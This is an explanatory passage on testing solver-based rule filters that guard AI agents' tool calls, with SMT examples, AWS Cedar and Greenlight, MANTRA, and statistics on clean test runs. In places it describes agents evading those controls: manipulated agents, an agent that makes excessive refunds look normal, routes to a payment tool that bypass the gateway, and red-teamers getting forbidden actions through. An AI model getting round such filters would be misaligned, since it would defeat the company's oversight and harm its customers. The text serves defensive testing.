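
Neither remedy detects a wrong rule or a wrong fact, because both solvers and the proof checker would work from the same formula. Those errors appear to be much more common than solver bugs, based on the available data. Sun and colleagues generated about ten million formulas, and 727 of them triggered a bug, about one in 14,000. The test of Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks described earlier wrongly passed 10 of 558 statements, and language models misread several percent of facts in some studies. These figures measure different things, and the solver figure can't be used as an error rate for a short rule about refunds, because the test formulas were designed to break solvers and averaged almost 5,000 bytes.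 But a company that has to choose should probably review its rules and sources of facts first, and reserve the second solver for actions such as large payments, where one wrong approval would be expensive.

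## Testing the filter before relying on it

A company can find many mistakes in its rules before the agent makes a real call. Some tests need only the rules and a solver, while others also need past calls or a description of how the tools behave. Running the tests in the order below saves work, because a contradiction or a rule with no effect would distort the results of later tests.

| Test | What it can reveal |
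|---|---|
| Search for facts under which the rules contradict each other | situations in which the filter refuses or permits everything |
| Search for a call that each rule permits and one that it blocks | rules with no effect |
| Try values at and next to each limit | wrong comparisons, units or rounding |
| Replay past calls | legitimate actions that the filter would refuse |
| Search for calls that the new rules permit and the old ones did not | accidental loosening |
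| Search short sequences of calls | missing or excessive rules about order |

### Contradictions and rules with no effect

The two definitions of `allowed` in the earlier cancellation example conflict only for certain bookings. Before deployment, the designer can have the solver look for such a booking by asking for facts under which neither verdict satisfies the rules:

```
(define-fun rules ((h Real) (cancelled Bool) (allowed Bool)) Bool
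  (and (= allowed (<= h 24.0))
       (= allowed cancelled)))
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(assert (>= hours 0.0))
(assert (not (rules hours airline_cancelled true)))
(assert (not (rules hours airline_cancelled false)))
(check-sat)          ; sat
```

The solver might return a 10-hour-old booking on a flight the airline has not cancelled. A result of "unsatisfiable" would mean that every possible booking has a consistent verdict. An encoding with several decision variables needs one such line for each combination of their values.

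The next test looks for rules that never permit anything or never block anything. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. One rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer has both tiers, so the rule permits nothing. The condition should have used "or". Another rule permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it permits the discount on every order.

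Rules that pass this test individually can still fail as a set. In a third example, one rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. Cedar lets a prohibition override a permission, so the solver finds no contradiction, but gold customers never get a refund. To find this mistake, the designer has to ask the solver for a gold customer's refund that the whole set permits. AWS runs such an analysis when someone attaches rules to the gateway between an agent and its tools. If the analysis finds an error, the operation fails and the author gets a description of the problem.

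### Limits and past calls

Another of the Cedar rules permits refunds if the amount is less than 500 dollars. AWS correctly explains that the rule always denies refunds over 500 dollars, but the rule also denies a refund of exactly 500. Testing it with 499, 500 and 501 would reveal this, so the company could check whether that is what it wants. The expected answers should come from whoever is responsible for the refund policy, because answers computed from the encoding would repeat any mistakes in it.

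A solver can find the limits by itself. The designer asks for an amount x such that the filter permits x but blocks x + 1. If the filter permits 499 but blocks 500, the solver returns 499. For time limits, a test case on a day when the clocks change is also useful.

To measure wrongful refusals, the designer runs the filter on past calls, and a reviewer judges each call it would have refused. Suppose the filter would refuse 60 of 5,000 past calls, and the reviewer finds that 45 of those were legitimate. At 10,000 calls a day, the filter would refuse about 90 legitimate calls daily. The reviewer also needs to read a random sample of the 4,940 calls the filter would permit, because any violations it missed would be among them.

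The replay has to use the facts as they stood at the time of each action. If it computes booking ages from today's date, a booking that a customer cancelled after 10 hours will look months old, and the filter will block the cancellation.

Replaying past calls is also a limited test. Staff rarely attempt what a manipulated agent might, so the records may contain no attacks. An agent changes its plan after a refusal, and a replay can't show what it would have done next.

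### What a new version permits

An edit that looks stricter can make the rules looser. In another of AWS's examples, customers get a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited-edition products. The author then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. To find out what changed, the solver looks for an order that the new rule permits and the old one did not, and then for the reverse:

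```
(declare-const quantity Int)
(declare-const limited Bool)
(define-fun old_ok () Bool
  (and (>= quantity 50) (not limited)))
(define-fun new_ok () Bool
  (and (>= quantity 50)
       (not (and limited (> quantity 200)))))

(push)
(assert (and new_ok (not old_ok)))
(check-sat)          ; sat, e.g. 73 limited-edition items
(pop)

(push)
(assert (and old_ok (not new_ok)))
(check-sat)          ; unsat
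(pop)
```

The new rule permits every order the old one did, plus others. Cedar's analysis tool reports such a change as "more permissive", and the rule's author has to decide whether they intended it.

Amazon was already making this comparison in 2018 with Zelkova, its tool for checking cloud access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students can't read the answers. In symbols, Zelkova checks whether

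X → Y

holds for every possible request. It does, so Y permits everything that X permits. The reverse fails, because Y also lets any stranger read the answers and lets students read the class roster. Someone who tested only students and assistants opening the exam and the answers would find that the two policies agree in all four cases.

A company can also compare its rules with a fixed limit instead of an older version. Backes and colleagues describe writing the limit as a policy in the same language as the rules. An upper limit might state that nobody outside the company may read customer files, and the solver then checks that the real policy allows nothing the limit forbids. A lower limit lists requests that must always be allowed. The comparison is PSPACE-complete with the wildcards that Amazon's policies allow in names, so it can be extremely slow in the worst case. In practice, Zelkova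 completed 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds, and Amazon ran it many millions of times a day.

### Searching sequences of calls

Comparing permissions one call at a time does not reveal mistakes about the order of calls. *MANTRA*, which builds compliance tests for agents from written manuals, looks for these mistakes by comparing two descriptions of the same manual. A language model writes both independently. The first lists the checks that the agent's calls must pass in a particular task. The second is a model of the domain that states when each tool may run and what it changes.

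In one task, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The agent should check the inventory and assign someone to fetch the monitor from the warehouse, and it must not order a new one. Suppose the checks leave out the ban on ordering. Z3 might then return this sequence:

check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker, create_purchase_order

A purchase order for an in-stock item passes every check, but the domain model allows purchase orders only for out-of-stock items. Either the checks are too loose or the model is too strict.

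Z3 also searches for a sequence that the model allows but that fails exactly one check. Such a sequence suggests that the check is too strict or the model is too loose. A language model judges which of the two is wrong and proposes a repair, ordinary code applies it, and the search starts again. This repeats for at most five rounds, and a person handles any conflict that remains.

The researchers generated 703 test cases from six manuals and kept 285, about 41%. They kept only 43 of 164 for the longest manual, an airline cabin safety guide of more than 16,000 words. They did not examine the unresolved conflicts, so some of the discarded cases may have been correct. The search would miss a case in which the language model made the same mistake in both descriptions, but the researchers inspected every case that passed and found no such mistakes.

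The search covered sequences of up to 16 calls. Longer sequences took much more time, especially when Z3 had to prove that no conflict exists. Many loopholes need fewer than 16 calls. Upgrading a ticket to make it cancellable takes only three, but the search finds such a loophole only if the domain model forbids it.

The researchers also ran six language models on the 285 tasks. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent had left out a required call. A filter can block a call if a required earlier call is missing, but it can't make the agent take a step it never proposes. Tests of a filter should therefore include tasks where the likely mistake is an omission.

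### Why the solver can stop before deployment

These searches need a solver because they cover calls that nobody has made yet. Once an agent has proposed a call and all its values are known, ordinary code can check it, as with the cancellation rule. AWS therefore uses a solver to analyse Cedar rules in advance and a simple evaluator to enforce them, so a solver timeout delays the person writing the rules instead of a customer.

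AWS keeps the evaluator fast by leaving loops and stored state out of the language. Evaluation time usually grows in proportion to input size, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict. The evaluator can also identify tools that the rules would deny regardless of the arguments. The gateway removes these from the list it shows the agent, so the agent doesn't waste calls on them.

The rules have no record of earlier calls, so a cap on a customer's total refunds works only if another part of the system keeps the total and supplies it with each request.

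The evaluator also has to interpret the rules the same way as the solver. If the solver treats "Gold" and "gold" as different and the evaluator does not, the proof covers a slightly different filter from the one in use. To check for such differences, the designer can have the solver generate a few thousand calls, including some at the limits, and compare its results with the evaluator's.

### AWS Greenlight

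AWS Greenlight, available in preview since December 2026, combines several of these tests in one service. A language model first drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of tool calls (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach unapproved resources. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would block.

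Greenlight also checks sequences of calls. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the solver checks every order in which the agent might call its tools, and rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. The service also flags permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and email any address could leak the records.

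After the company approves the rules, AWS's gateway or an open-source sandbox enforces them outside the agent, which can neither see nor change them. The agent can use only the tools and network destinations the company has allowed. Later, the company can submit records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes new rules for approval. The proposals need careful review, because an agent that has been paying excessive refunds for a month could make such refunds look like normal practice. Comparing each proposal with the old rules would show what it newly permits.

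An AWS director told Millward (2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*) that the service provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that companies will have to test each rule only once. A proof covers every situation in the solver's model, so the company doesn't need to repeat it for each customer. But a new tool or an edited rule changes the model, and the company then has to run the analysis again.

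The guarantee also has conditions. CBINEWS reports Dickson's summary of the assumptions that AWS lists in its documentation. Each of them suggests a test that a company could run itself:

| Assumption or limit | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Tools report correctly what they did | Make a test copy of the identity check return "verified" for the wrong person, and see whether anything later catches it |
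| Greenlight knows who is a manager only if a rule or a tool call supplies this | Have a user claim to be a manager |
| A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another | Send "Gold", "gold" and "GOLD" |
| The permission check covers only the runtime and gateway that the company names | Try to reach the payment tool by another route |

The documentation also describes how the analysis rounds numbers and which checks can end without a result. Dickson praises AWS for being open about these limits, but he points out that proving a rulebook consistent doesn't prove it right. Platzer similarly objects that nobody can prove a translation from English correct.

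Dickson advises companies to start new rules in a mode that only records what they would block, and to name a person responsible for each rule. Until a company trusts the rules, he would also keep a person involved in any action it can't undo. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule was written for. If it tries to use an unapproved tool, Greenlight blocks the call. An unforeseen use of an approved tool is harder to handle, and a company should test a few such uses before relying on the service.

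### What 100% conformance means

A filter can conform 100% to its encoded rules and still allow violations of the written policy. Suppose customers try to cancel 100 bookings, and the policy forbids 20 of the cancellations because the bookings are too old. If the encoding contains the faulty one-way version of the 24-hour rule, the filter permits all 100, so its conformance to the policy is only 80%.

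Agent-C and *Soteria* scored 100% when tested against the same encoded rules they enforce. Such a score shows that the filter works and that the agent found no way around it, but not that the rules are right.

Winston and colleagues measured their 29% of invalid calls against the calls that the benchmark expected. This standard is more independent because their encoding could not influence it, but it may count some permitted calls as invalid. These figures therefore don't show that Agent-C enforces its policy better than Winston and colleagues' filter.

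To measure how often its filter allows policy violations, a company needs people who have not seen the encoding to judge a sample of runs against the original policy document. It should also report how many tasks the agent completes, since a filter that blocks every call allows no violations.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even with independent judges, a run of tests without a violation leaves some doubt. If the true rate of violations is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

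(1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that fails once in 100 calls has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance, or about one in 20, of passing a 300-call test without a failure. After such a pass, the 95% confidence upper bound on the filter's failure rate is therefore about 1%. At 10,000 calls a day, a 1% rate would be 100 violations daily.

To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves open, one sets the formula equal to 0.05 and solves for p. The result is close to 3/n:

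| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only test calls in which the agent could break a rule count as trials. If a tenth of the test calls come near a limit, the company needs 30,000 calls to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% for the calls near a limit.

Repeated runs of the same task add less coverage than the same number of different tasks would. In the tests of *MANTRA*, each model attempted 285 tasks five times, for a total of 1,425 runs. If no task in a test set involves a group booking, repeating the tasks will not reveal a fault in the rule for group bookings.

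The calculation also assumes that future calls resemble the test calls, and an attacker will choose calls that don't. So a company should also pay testers to try to get forbidden actions past the filter. It should give them the encoded rules and add every trick that works to the cases it reruns after each change.
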